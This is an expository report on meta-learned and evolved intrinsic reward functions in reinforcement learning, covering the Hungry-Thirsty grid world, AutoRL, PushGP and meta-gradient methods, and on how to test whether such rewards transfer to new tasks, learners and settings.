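# Transfer experiments with meta-learned and evolved intrinsic reward functions

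## Intrinsic rewards and the search that finds them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the squares of a board or the angles of a robot's joints, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Many tasks are divided into episodes that have a definite end, such as one game or one walk to a goal, while others continue indefinitely. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with a discount factor slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

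Usually a single reward both defines success for the designer and supplies the signal from which the agent learns. Sorg's doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), separates these roles and uses chess to show why one might want to. A chess program rewarded only for winning gets very little feedback. It may learn faster if it is also rewarded for taking the opposing queen, even though the designer cares only about winning. The task reward, or extrinsic reward, defines what the designer wants. The intrinsic reward is the signal the agent receives to improve its learning, either alone or added to the task reward.

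The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it refers to doing something for its own sake, as in play or curiosity. Many intrinsic rewards resemble curiosity, such as the bonuses designers have long written by hand for reaching rarely visited states or encountering events the agent failed to predict. This report uses the term more broadly, so a small penalty for being thirsty can also qualify. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no hard line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, and that they differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on success.

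Researchers have also used automatic search to choose the reward. Ackley and Littman evolved reward signals in 1991, Uchibe and Doya used evolution to find intrinsic rewards in 2008, and a general statement of the problem followed in 2009. Some researchers have since tested whether a reward found this way still helps with agents or tasks that the search did not use.

### The optimal reward problem

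The search for reward functions is modelled on evolution. Animals inherit food as a reward, rather than learning during their lives that it is good, because ancestors with that reward left more offspring. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formulates this as an optimisation problem. The problem consists of an agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history in an environment. The optimal reward function is the candidate that gives the agent the highest expected fitness.

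Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, write the same problem for an intrinsic reward $r_\eta$ with adjustable parameters $\eta$. The search looks for the $\eta$ that maximises

$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim\Theta,\;\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\eta(\tau\mid\theta_0)}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]\Big],\qquad G^{\text{life}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}.$$

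Here $r_{t+1}$ is the task reward that follows the action at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $T$ is the number of steps in a lifetime. A lifetime is one complete training run from random initialisation, which usually spans many episodes. $G^{\text{life}}$ is the total discounted task reward that the agent collects while it learns, including during its poor early attempts. The history of that lifetime is $\tau$, which has probability $p_\eta(\tau\mid\theta_0)$ when the agent starts with policy parameters $\theta_0$ and trains on $r_\eta$. The outer expectation averages over starting policies drawn from a distribution $\Theta$ and tasks $\mathcal{T}$ drawn from $p(\mathcal{T})$.

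The sum does not include the intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward's parameters $\eta$ affect the score only through learning. After each step, the agent's update rule $f$ sets the policy parameters to $\theta_t=f(\theta_{t-1},\eta)$. A candidate that produces very large intrinsic rewards therefore scores no higher unless the resulting policy earns more task reward.

Finding an intrinsic reward involves two nested searches. In the inner loop, an agent learns a policy as usual, within one lifetime, from whatever reward it has. The outer loop compares lifetimes and changes the reward. It therefore evaluates a reward in combination with a learner, which includes the agent, its learning algorithm, its network if it has one, and its settings.

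Singh and colleagues point out that, by definition, the optimal reward can never do worse than the task reward on expected fitness if the task reward is among the candidates. This guarantee applies only to the true optimum, which practical searches only approximate, and it holds for one agent and one distribution of environments. It also doesn't establish when the optimum does strictly better. Singh and colleagues explain such gains by arguing that intrinsic rewards compensate for an agent's limits. An agent with unlimited time in an unchanging environment, an adequate representation of the state and an algorithm that converges would do fine on the task reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) develop this into a general claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, and the size of the benefit varies with how long an agent lives and how far ahead it plans.

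### The Hungry-Thirsty grid world

The first worked example in the 2009 paper uses a six-by-six grid, with barriers that divide it into four rooms and gaps that connect them. One corner holds an endless supply of food and another an endless supply of water. These corners differ between environments but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime, a single run of 75,000 steps with no episodes. The agent can move in the four compass directions, though moves sometimes fail. It can also eat, which works only at the food, and drink, which works only at the water.

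Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst for about ten steps on average, because thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. Fitness increases by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, so an agent that stays at the food soon becomes thirsty and can no longer eat.

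The agent learns by Q-learning with a lookup table. For every state $s$ and action $a$, it stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward to come. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. It acts at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The state consists of the agent's two coordinates, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty.

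Each candidate reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, regardless of location. Singh and colleagues evaluated all 3,240 candidates. For each one, they simulated lifetimes in randomly sampled environments and averaged the fitness. They repeated this over a coarse grid of values for $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ and kept the best average. Each reward was therefore scored with the learner settings that suited it best, so its score may overstate how well it works with other settings.

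The winning reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry and not thirsty, 0.5 for not hungry and not thirsty, and 1.0 for not hungry and thirsty. The last value has little effect, though it appears to favour thirst, because a thirsty agent cannot eat and so can reach that state only when thirst returns on the very step of a meal. The agent is hungry for nearly all its life, so its behaviour is shaped by the difference between −0.01 and −0.05, which amounts to a thirst penalty of 0.04.

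Singh and colleagues compared this reward with the best rewards that distinguish only hungry from not hungry. Every candidate that beat the best of these had a positive thirst penalty. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell on both sides, within a fairly narrow range. Heavier penalties kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life, but it ate less because staying near the water had become too attractive.

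Penalizing thirst can raise fitness, even though drinking is worthless in itself, because it makes a drink beneficial to the agent immediately. If only food is rewarded, the value of a drink has to spread back through the lookup table from a later meal, one square at a time, along a path that the agent must first find by chance. The agent may also become thirsty again before it reaches the food. Two neighbouring corners are at least five moves apart, and even if no move fails, the chance of covering five steps before thirst returns is only about six in ten. With the thirst penalty, a drink brings ten steps of relief on average and so avoids roughly 0.4 in penalty, somewhat less than the 0.5 for a meal. This calculation is not in the paper, but it fits the finding that the penalty had to be strong enough to teach drinking and too weak to replace eating.

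Part of a learned reward's advantage can also come from how it interacts with the learner's initial value estimates, an effect that is easy to mistake for the first. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a reward that was positive for eating and exactly zero otherwise did very badly, much worse than one that also punished hunger slightly. They presumed that this was because the table of values starts near zero. If ordinary steps bring a small negative reward, the values of actions the agent has tried fall below those of actions it has not, so it tries the others. A comparison with the plain task reward alone would credit the learned reward with the whole advantage, so they also included the best two-valued food reward.

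### Coefficients, networks and programs

The Hungry-Thirsty reward is an instance of the simplest form that a learned reward can take, a few coefficients on features that a person has chosen. A second example, from Singh and colleagues, shows how much the choice of features can contribute. A bird forages in three dead-end corridors on a three-by-three grid. A worm sits at the end of one of them, and when the bird eats it another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see the worm until it stands on the same square. It plans with a learned model that treats its current observation as the full state, which it is not. The reward has two coefficients:

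$$r(s,a)=\beta_F\,\phi_F(s)+\beta_c\Big(1-\frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\Big).$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ counts the steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$, given its history $h$. The second term rewards the bird for taking actions it has not taken recently in that state. With the plain task reward, $\beta_F=1$ and $\beta_c=0$, the bird ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, because the faulty model predicts food where the bird has found it before and the bird gets stuck. It ate 60.5 when moving randomly and 408.7 with the best coefficients, 0.147 and 0.989. The search found the balance between the two terms, but the researchers had included the recency feature because they expected systematic exploration to help.

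With so few numbers, one can try them all, or sample them more finely where the scores look promising. Evolution scales to larger searches. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe an evolution strategy as an algorithm that draws a batch of candidates around a current average, scores each one, and moves the average towards the best. It needs only the scores, but each score requires at least one training run. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, tested evolution on a small scale in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions and assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to the ball being in each, which makes eight possible reward functions. After every million training steps, they dropped the worst candidate for each goal and added new variants. For the goal of winning, the surviving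 candidate gave a reward only when the ball was past the opponent's paddle.

Gradient methods can also tune coefficients, as *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) showed, but they have mainly been used with the second form, a neural network that computes the reward. The network of Zheng and colleagues is recurrent, so it carries a memory from step to step. It takes in all states, actions, task rewards and episode endings from the lifetime so far and outputs one number per step. It can therefore reward the agent for visiting a place early in a lifetime and stop once the agent has been there often.

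Such a network has far too many parameters for trial and error over whole lifetimes to be attractive, so Zheng and colleagues compute a meta-gradient, the gradient of later task return with respect to the reward's parameters. The learner first updates its policy on the intrinsic reward, $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$, where $J_\eta$ is the expected intrinsic return. The new parameters $\theta'$ depend on $\eta$ in a way one can differentiate. The updated policy then acts and earns some task reward, and the chain rule connects that result to $\eta$:

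$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{\text{life}}_t\,\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\eta\theta_t\,\big].$$

The first two factors measure how a change in the policy $\pi$ would alter the task return from step $t$ onwards, and the last measures how a change in the reward would alter the policy. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through, so the method differentiates through only a fixed number and uses a second network to estimate the remaining task return.

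Zheng, Oh and Singh introduced the basic step in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). In that version, the policy learns from the sum of task and intrinsic reward, while the intrinsic reward's parameters are trained on task reward alone. Both are learned within one lifetime on one task. In the 2020 version, the policy learns from the intrinsic reward only, and only the intrinsic reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next.

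The third form is a short program that computes the reward from the agent's experience. A curiosity program might train a small network to predict the next state and return the prediction error as the reward, so that the agent gets more reward for surprising events. In that case the search finds the procedure, and the network learns from scratch in every lifetime. Program search assembles candidates from a set of operations, runs each inside a learner, and keeps those whose learners score well. Genetic programming is a type of program search that produces new candidates by altering programs or exchanging parts between them. Niekum and colleagues applied it to reward functions soon after the first exhaustive searches.

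### Why a good score may not carry over

All three methods score a reward by the task return that particular learners achieve on particular tasks. As the formula for $J(\eta)$ shows, this score depends on the distribution of tasks, the starting policies, the update rule $f$ and the lifetime $T$. If any of these changes, the old score no longer estimates how well the reward works under the new conditions.

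Experiments show directly that the best reward changes with these factors. In another grid world, Sorg found that it depended on the learner's exploration rate as well as on the time available. Singh and colleagues ran one of their experiments, in which the agent must open boxes to reach food, under two conditions. When food was present throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half open. When lifetimes were twice as long and food appeared only in the second half, the best reward gave −0.01 for the same state, which still encouraged opening boxes because most other hungry states earned −0.05. They did not report how much worse an agent would have done with the other condition's reward.

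Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a reward can stay useful after a change in what the actions do, because it specifies what to aim for and a new learner can work out how to get there. The same change can immediately make a policy useless, since a policy specifies how to act. Using a reward takes time, however, because it has no effect until the learner has learned from it. The thirst penalty is a small example of a reward that transfers, since it contains no information about where the water is and so works equally well wherever the water is. But thirst returned at the same rate in every environment of that search, and only a narrow range of penalties was useful. A further experiment would have to test whether 0.04 would remain a good value if thirst came back half as often, or if the agent planned ahead instead of filling in a table.

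## What counts as a transfer test

To run that experiment on the thirst penalty, an experimenter would keep the penalty at 0.04, give it to a new agent with an empty table of values, halve the rate at which thirst returns, and count how much the agent eats. This would be a complete test of reward transfer. In such a test, the reward's coefficients, network parameters or code stay as the search left them, the learner starts from random initialisation, and some stated feature of the task, environment, learner or time span differs from what the search used. This difference is called the shift. The experimenter judges the transferred reward only by the task reward the new learner earns.

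Training a new learner does not by itself make an experiment a transfer test. Zheng and colleagues train new agents on tasks from the same distribution as before. This checks how well the search worked, since $J(\eta)$ is an average over such agents and tasks. The result is a useful reference point, but the distribution of agents and tasks has not changed.

### Moving the policy instead of the reward

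Policy transfer moves a trained policy to a new setting. It is easy to mistake for reward transfer when the policy was trained on a searched reward. A quick check is whether any learning took place in the new setting. If not, the reward could affect the result only through the policy it had helped to produce.

The navigation experiments with AutoRL, a Google system that tunes rewards by evolution, need this check. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot with a laser range-finder to drive to a nearby goal or follow a given path. For the drive to a goal, the task reward depended only on whether the robot arrived. The intrinsic reward was a weighted sum of six terms: a constant for every step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and arrival. AutoRL chose the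 weights with an evolution strategy and tested each set by training a new policy for 5 million steps on a floor of 23 by 18 metres with no moving obstacles. It ran 1,000 trials of about 12 hours each.

Chiang and colleagues then tested the finished policies in three simulated office buildings, 6.8 to 30.1 times the size of the training floor, as well as among up to 40 moving obstacles and on a real robot. In the three buildings, the path-following policy succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a policy with hand-picked settings. The policy for driving to a goal succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86.5% with hand-picked settings. This is policy transfer because no policy learned in the new buildings.

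The searched reward may still have contributed. The hand-tuned policies kept switching between forward and reverse, which is risky for a robot whose laser does not scan behind it, while the AutoRL policies drove smoothly forward. But AutoRL had also chosen the network sizes and, for path following, the waypoint spacing, so even the comparison between policies does not isolate the reward. A test of reward transfer would have trained new policies from scratch in one of the large buildings, some with the searched reward weights and some with the hand-picked ones.

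One step in AutoRL does meet the definition. After finding the reward weights with networks of a fixed size, the system kept those weights and trained new learners with other layer sizes, so the shift is in the network. This step provides only weak evidence, because AutoRL ranked the learners by how much of the searched reward they collected, which may not match how often they completed the task, and Chiang and colleagues did not train the same networks on the task reward alone. They saw fewer bad trials than in the search for reward weights. This is consistent with a reward that suits many networks, but the earlier search also had to try many bad rewards, which could explain the difference.

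*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied AutoRL to four simulated bodies that have to walk or stand up. It used two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and two scoring rules. One rule counted only the distance covered or the height reached, and the other was the benchmark's standard return, which also counts effort and staying upright. Each of the sixteen combinations had its own search. The largest gain was on the most complex body, a humanoid, when it was trained with SAC and scored on distance. It did 489% better with searched reward weights than with the standard reward and a search over learning rates and other settings.

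Although the experiments span several bodies and algorithms, no reward found for one was tested on another. The weights found by the search differ a great deal. For the humanoid that has to stand up, scored on height, the weight on staying alive was 0.97 with SAC and 0.02 with PPO. Very different weights can train equally good policies, so this difference doesn't show that either reward would have failed with the other algorithm, and Faust and colleagues did not try swapping them. Their "cross-evaluation" took policies from searches under one scoring rule and scored them by the other, which changes how a finished policy is measured but not the reward or the learner.

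### Rewards that change along with their learner

A learned reward can also help a great deal without being used outside the lifetime in which it was learned. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* trains the reward and the policy together from random initial values for 50 million steps, separately for each of 15 Atari video games. The learned reward improved on the task-only baseline in all 15 games, and by more than ten percent in nine. In a second set of experiments, with five simulated bodies and task reward that arrived only every 20 steps, it improved performance in four and reduced it in one. The researchers froze some of the game rewards at the end of good runs to see how they varied from moment to moment, but they paired each with the policy from the same run and let neither learn any further. Zheng and colleagues later named the lack of generalisation to different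 agents as a limitation of this method.

Freezing such a reward and giving it to a beginner would be a good transfer test. The reward may not help the beginner much, because a reward that changes along with its learner ends up suited to an experienced one. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a corridor of eight squares. The agent picks up trash at the left end and earns 1 for each load it brings to a bin at the right end. Between these scored episodes, called matches, it practises on a learned intrinsic reward and receives no task reward. The researchers paused the policy at two points and let the practice reward settle. At the first match, the practice reward was higher towards the right, which encourages the agent to go to the bin. By match 200 the agent reliably delivered one load, and the practice reward was highest when the agent was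 at the left end without trash, which encourages it to come back for another load.

A new learner would need at least fourteen moves, to the bin and back, to first reach that state. The later reward is therefore probably a poor one to start with, though Rajendran and colleagues did not test it on a new learner.

Their larger experiments do change the environment. In Pong the agent practised against a wall and played its matches against an opponent, and in PacMan it practised in a maze without ghosts. The agents that practised learned faster per match than those that did not. But a single learner alternates between practice and matches, keeping its policy as it switches. The practice reward keeps adapting and applies only in practice, so only the policy has to work in both environments.

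### The kinds of shift

Reward-transfer tests differ widely in what they change. Zheng and colleagues reversed the meanings of actions. They also switched the learner from actor-critic, which trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward, to Q-learning. In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for curiosity programs in a small grid world with images as input and lifetimes of 2,500 steps. They then ran the programs on simulated machines that supply lists of numbers, with lifetimes of up to 500,000 steps. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a test with an action that did not exist during the search. The table lists eight kinds of shift and a typical way each could spoil a reward.

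| Shift | Example | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task parameters | Thirst returns half as often | The old balance between coefficients no longer fits |
| Layout | Food and water move to other corners | A reward for particular places leads to the wrong ones |
| Observation and action format | Joint angles replace images | A network built for the old inputs cannot run |
| Action meanings | Left and right change places | A reward for particular actions favours the wrong ones |
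| Learning algorithm | Q-learning replaces actor-critic | The new learner has different weaknesses |
| Network | Layers become narrower | The policy cannot represent what the reward encourages |
| Lifetime length | 500,000 steps replace 2,500 | A bonus for exploring fades too early or too late |
| Newly available actions | A free action restores the agent's needs | The agent collects reward without doing the task |

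These shifts can't be measured on a common scale. One building can be thirty times larger than another, but no such ratio describes the difference between Q-learning and actor-critic. Comparing shifts by how much they reduce performance doesn't solve this, because the reduction depends on the reward. For instance, the thirst penalty should still work wherever the water is moved, but it might not work after a modest change in how fast thirst returns.

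The two reward networks from Zheng's group would also respond differently to the same shift. The Atari version outputs a separate reward for each action, so swapping left and right would assign those rewards to the wrong moves. The later version, according to Zheng and colleagues, rewards changes of state rather than actions, so the swap should harm it much less. Success under one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of success under another, even if the first shift looks large.

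A test can also combine several shifts, as when Alet and colleagues change the task, the input format and the lifetime together. A good result then covers the whole combination, but a bad one would not show which change caused the failure.

### What to compare a moved reward with

Suppose a search finds a reward in one set of mazes, and a new learner trained on it in a different set reaches the goal in half of its attempts, a score of 0.50 (all numbers in this example are invented). The score means little without knowing how learners trained on other rewards would score in the same mazes.

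The first comparison is with the task-only baseline, the same learner trained on the task reward alone. Suppose this baseline scores 0.20. The moved reward has then helped by 0.30, whereas a score below 0.20 would have made it worse than no intrinsic reward at all. A moved reward should at least beat this baseline, but that is an easy test to pass. When task reward is rare, many crude signals beat the baseline, as a small punishment for every step on which the agent was hungry did in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

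To learn how much was there to gain, one repeats the search in the new mazes, with the same budget and the same set of candidates. Say that the reward found this way scores 0.80. The share of the attainable gain that survived the move is

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{moved}-\text{task-only}}{\text{re-searched}-\text{task-only}}=\frac{0.50-0.20}{0.80-0.20}=0.5.$$

The moved reward kept half of the gain. If the re-searched score had been 0.52 and the moved score the same, it would have kept nearly all of the gain. The share is negative when the moved reward hurts performance, and it exceeds one when the new search finds nothing as good as the old reward. The re-searched reward needs to be scored on new lifetimes, because noise in the search scores tends to make the winner look better than it is.

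Errors in all three scores affect the share. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.05, the share of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The share is much less certain when even the re-searched reward gains little. If the re-searched reward reached only 0.25 and the moved one 0.24, the share would be 0.8, with a standard error of about 1.3.

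Suppose a hand-written bonus, such as one for visiting new squares, also scores 0.55. The moved reward still kept half of the attainable gain, but in these mazes the search added nothing over the hand-written bonus. A new search would still be worth running, because it would raise the score from 0.55 to 0.80. Such a comparison is fair only if both rewards get the same amount of tuning. In the Atari experiments, the learned reward was compared with a constant bonus for every step survived. The researchers chose the size of that bonus on two games and used it for all 15, but tuned the weight of the learned reward separately for each game. The learned reward did better in 13 of the 15, and part of that lead may come from the tuning.

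A random-search control tests whether the evolution strategy itself contributed to the result. The experimenter draws as many random candidates as the evolution strategy tried, keeps the best, and transfers that one too. If it also scores about 0.50, the result is due to the set of candidates and the selection among them, and the evolution strategy contributed little. Rajendran and colleagues used a different control, a reward network with fixed random weights and no selection. Agents that practised on it did very badly in both games, so the benefit of practice depended on what the reward network had learned.

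*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* has an unusually full set of such comparisons for its searched reward: PPO on the task reward alone, a bonus for novelty within the episode, the best reward from a random search with an equal budget, and a hand-wired reward as a reference. The hand-wired reward replaces a new search as the estimate of how much better a reward could do. It takes much less compute, but a person's best attempt may fall short of what a search would find, which would make the share look too high.

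The main obstacle to repeating the search is the compute it takes. Chiang and colleagues would have had to run another 1,000 trials in every new building. Faust and colleagues, by contrast, had already run a separate search with each algorithm on each body. They would have needed only a few runs of PPO with the weights found for SAC to measure how well those weights transferred.

### Common flaws

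Researchers may have already used a test environment to choose part of what they are testing. Alet and colleagues, for instance, used a simulated lunar lander to choose the formula that combines curiosity with task reward, and then used it again as one of the test environments. The curiosity programs themselves came from the grid world, so the lander was a new environment for the programs, but the complete reward had already been partly chosen on it. A task counts as held out only if it wasn't used to choose any part that came out of a search, including formulas and settings.

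Many runs on few tasks are another weakness. Researchers usually repeat a training run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and other chance events. More seeds give a more precise answer for that task and no information about the next one. If a reward's benefit varies between tasks with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{task}}$, and between runs on the same task with $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, then $n$ runs on each of $K$ tasks estimate the average benefit with a standard error of

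$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{Kn}}.$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 between tasks and 0.10 between runs on the same task, thirty runs on a single held-out task leave a standard error of about 0.15, nearly all of it from the choice of task. Spreading the thirty runs evenly over ten tasks reduces the error to about 0.05. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* has one held-out task, so its transfer result applies only to that task, regardless of how many seeds were run.

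Retuning is harder to rule out. If researchers adjust the learning rate or the weight of the intrinsic reward in the new setting and report the best result, a small part of the search has taken place there. They can avoid this by keeping all hyperparameters fixed, but some shifts do not allow it. A change of algorithm brings new hyperparameters, such as the exploration rate that Q-learning needs and an actor-critic learner may not have. In that case, the task-only baseline and the hand-designed bonus should get as many tuning attempts as the transferred reward.

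## New tasks from the family used in training

The mildest shift changes only the task and keeps the observations, actions and learner the same. For example, the goal may move to another point on a table, or the food to another corner. A held-out goal from the same region as the training goals is an easier test than one outside that region. It is also easier than a different kind of task, such as opening a drawer when the search used only puck-pushing tasks.

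A reward may suit an unseen task because it doesn't refer to any particular task, as with the thirst penalty. If the best reward differs from task to task, the reward function needs information about the new task, which can come from a description of it or from the learner's experience in it.

### Evolved formulas

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) returned to the Hungry-Thirsty grid world and searched for a reward by genetic programming instead of trying every candidate on a coarse grid of values. The search used PushGP, which evolves programs in a language called Push. A Push program is a sequence of numbers, variables and instructions that work on a stack, a list of values that can be added or removed only at the top. A number or variable is added to the stack. An instruction such as "multiply" replaces the top two values with their product,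 or does nothing if there are too few values. Every sequence therefore runs, so PushGP can cut up and recombine programs without producing invalid ones.

For example, let $h$ be 1 when the agent is hungry and $t$ be 1 when it is thirsty, and let each be 0 otherwise. The program "$t$, −0.04, multiply, $h$, −0.01, multiply, add" computes $-0.04t-0.01h$. An agent that is both hungry and thirsty gets −0.05, and one that is only hungry gets −0.01, the values Singh and colleagues found for those two states. A mutation could change −0.04 to −0.043, which a coarse grid would miss, or replace $t$ with another variable.

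Push can express any computable function, but these programs probably resembled ordinary formulas. Langdon, who compiles a genetic programming bibliography, notes that the experiments in a longer article on the method used only floating-point numbers.

PushGP scored each candidate by its fitness across a distribution of environments, as the exhaustive search had. With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward did better than the best reward from the exhaustive search. Niekum attributes this to the finer choice of values. Letting the program also read the agent's two coordinates improved the result slightly, although this larger search lagged until about the tenth generation. Niekum also added two or four useless inputs, random integers between 0 and 4, and these slowed the search relatively little.

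These experiments did not test the rewards on held-out tasks. Food can be in any of four corners and water in any of the other three, so there are twelve possible environments. Random draws cover all twelve after about 37 tries on average, so a search over many programs will have used each one many times. The comparison shows that, for the same twelve environments, evolution found a better reward than the exhaustive search did. Niekum mentions transfer only as a possible future use, reasoning that an evolved reward captures what a set of tasks has in common.

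A proper test would have been easy to run by evolving the reward on eight of the twelve arrangements and training new agents on the other four. A formula that uses only hunger and thirst should pass, as the thirst penalty would. The formula with coordinates is less certain to pass. Food and water are always in corners, so it could reward agents for being in corners. That would still work in the four remaining arrangements, but it would mislead an agent whose food had moved to the middle of a room. If food was mostly on the left in the eight training arrangements, the formula could also favour the left. Niekum did not print the evolved formulas, so readers can't check whether they favoured particular locations.

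*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), the longer article, names three kinds of problem where searching for a reward may be especially useful: distributions of environments, environments that change over time, and short lifetimes. Langdon's notes describe the improvement as statistically significant but apparently slight in an unchanging environment, and larger when the environment changed or the agents lived only briefly. This fits the view of Singh and colleagues that intrinsic rewards compensate for an agent's limits. Even a careful test would have had trouble measuring what share of the gain transferred in the unchanging grid world, because the gain was small to begin with.

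### Rewards computed from the new task's reward

PushGP produces one formula for the whole family of tasks. In *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (2013), Guo, Singh and Lewis let the intrinsic reward differ from task to task. Their agent meets a sequence of tasks and improves its intrinsic reward while working on each one. Each finished task supplies a training example that pairs the task reward with an intrinsic reward that worked well for it. From these pairs the agent learns a reward mapping, a function that takes a task reward and outputs an intrinsic reward. On the next task, the agent uses the mapping to get an initial intrinsic reward, then adjusts it. Agents with the mapping outperformed agents that carried policies from task to task.

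Because the agent keeps adjusting the reward, the experiment measures the value of a good starting point, not how well the mapped reward would have done if it had stayed fixed. The method also requires the task reward in a form that the mapping can take as input before learning begins, such as a list of what each object is worth, so it can't be used when the agent can discover its goal only by reaching it. Each task yields just one example, so the mapping can't be reliable until the agent has completed a fair number of tasks.

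A poorly chosen reward can do more harm under some methods than under others. Reward shaping adds a bonus to the task reward for apparent progress. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where the function $\Phi$, called a potential, assigns a number to every state. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

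$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. The agent does not choose its starting state, and the other term disappears if the potential is zero at the end of an episode. Every policy then collects the same total bonus from a given start. A potential learned on earlier tasks can speed up or slow down learning in a new one, but it can't make the wrong goal the best one to pursue.

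Zou and colleagues, in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), learned to shape task rewards into a denser signal. Niekum gave up the protection of potential-based shaping. He points out that a learner can "learn away" potential-based bonuses, which Wiewiora showed in 2003 to be equivalent to different initial value estimates. Niekum wanted rewards that define a new, easier problem whose solution is close to that of the original. If such a reward fits a new task badly, further training only makes the learner better at the wrong problem.

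### A reward network trained by reinforcement learning

In *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024), the information about the new task comes from the learner's experience. A recurrent network outputs the intrinsic reward, as in the work of Zheng and colleagues on rewards learned over many lifetimes, but the outer loop treats this network as a second reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the rewards it gives.

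At each step the network takes in the learner's state and action, the probability the policy gave to that action, the sparse task reward, and a marker for the start of an episode. It also takes in its own previous output and the probability of that output. From these it computes a probability distribution over rewards, and the learner trains on a value drawn from that distribution, never on the task reward.

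Because the rewards are random draws, the outer loop can discover which ones help by trial and error. Let $\rho_\phi(u_t\mid h_t)$ be the probability density that the network, with parameters $\phi$, assigns to the intrinsic reward $u_t$ after the history $h_t$. In its simplest form, the outer loop follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\phi\log\rho_\phi(u_t\mid h_t)\Big],$$

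where $A_t$ estimates how much better than expected the learner went on to do. Rewards that came before good results become more likely. Pappalardo and colleagues use PPO for this, which also limits how far each update can change the network.

Unlike the meta-gradient, this expression contains no derivative of the learner's parameters with respect to the reward, so the outer loop needs no access to the learner's internals and avoids a calculation that takes a lot of compute. However, the expression is noisy, because the learner updates its policy on 2,000 rewards at once and its later results are the only evidence of which ones helped. Pappalardo and colleagues remove some of the noise by leaving out of $A_t$ any return that the learner earned before its next policy update. An intrinsic reward can't have influenced that return, because the learner had not yet trained on that reward.

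The experiments use MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. Each class of task covers one job, such as pressing a button, and its variations differ in the position of the object or goal. The observation has 39 numbers, mainly the positions of the gripper and the objects. The action has four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for its grip. The goal position is set to zeros in the observation, so the learner has to find the goal through experience.

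All episodes last $T=500$ steps. The sparse reward is $1-0.7\,n/T$ when the arm first reaches the goal configuration after $n$ steps. If the arm never reaches it, the reward is −0.2 at the end of the episode. Reaching the goal after 100 steps gives a reward of 0.86, and reaching it on the last step gives 0.3.

During the search, the outer loop scored lifetimes by a shaped reward, here meaning a hand-written reward that gives frequent feedback on progress and is not necessarily a potential-based bonus. The reward network received only the sparse reward as input, even during the search, so it could run without the shaped reward in the test.

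A lifetime lasted 6,000 steps, or twelve episodes. The learner was a PPO agent with random initial weights, and it updated its policy only twice, after 2,000 and 4,000 steps. It went over each batch of experience 64 times.

#### New positions

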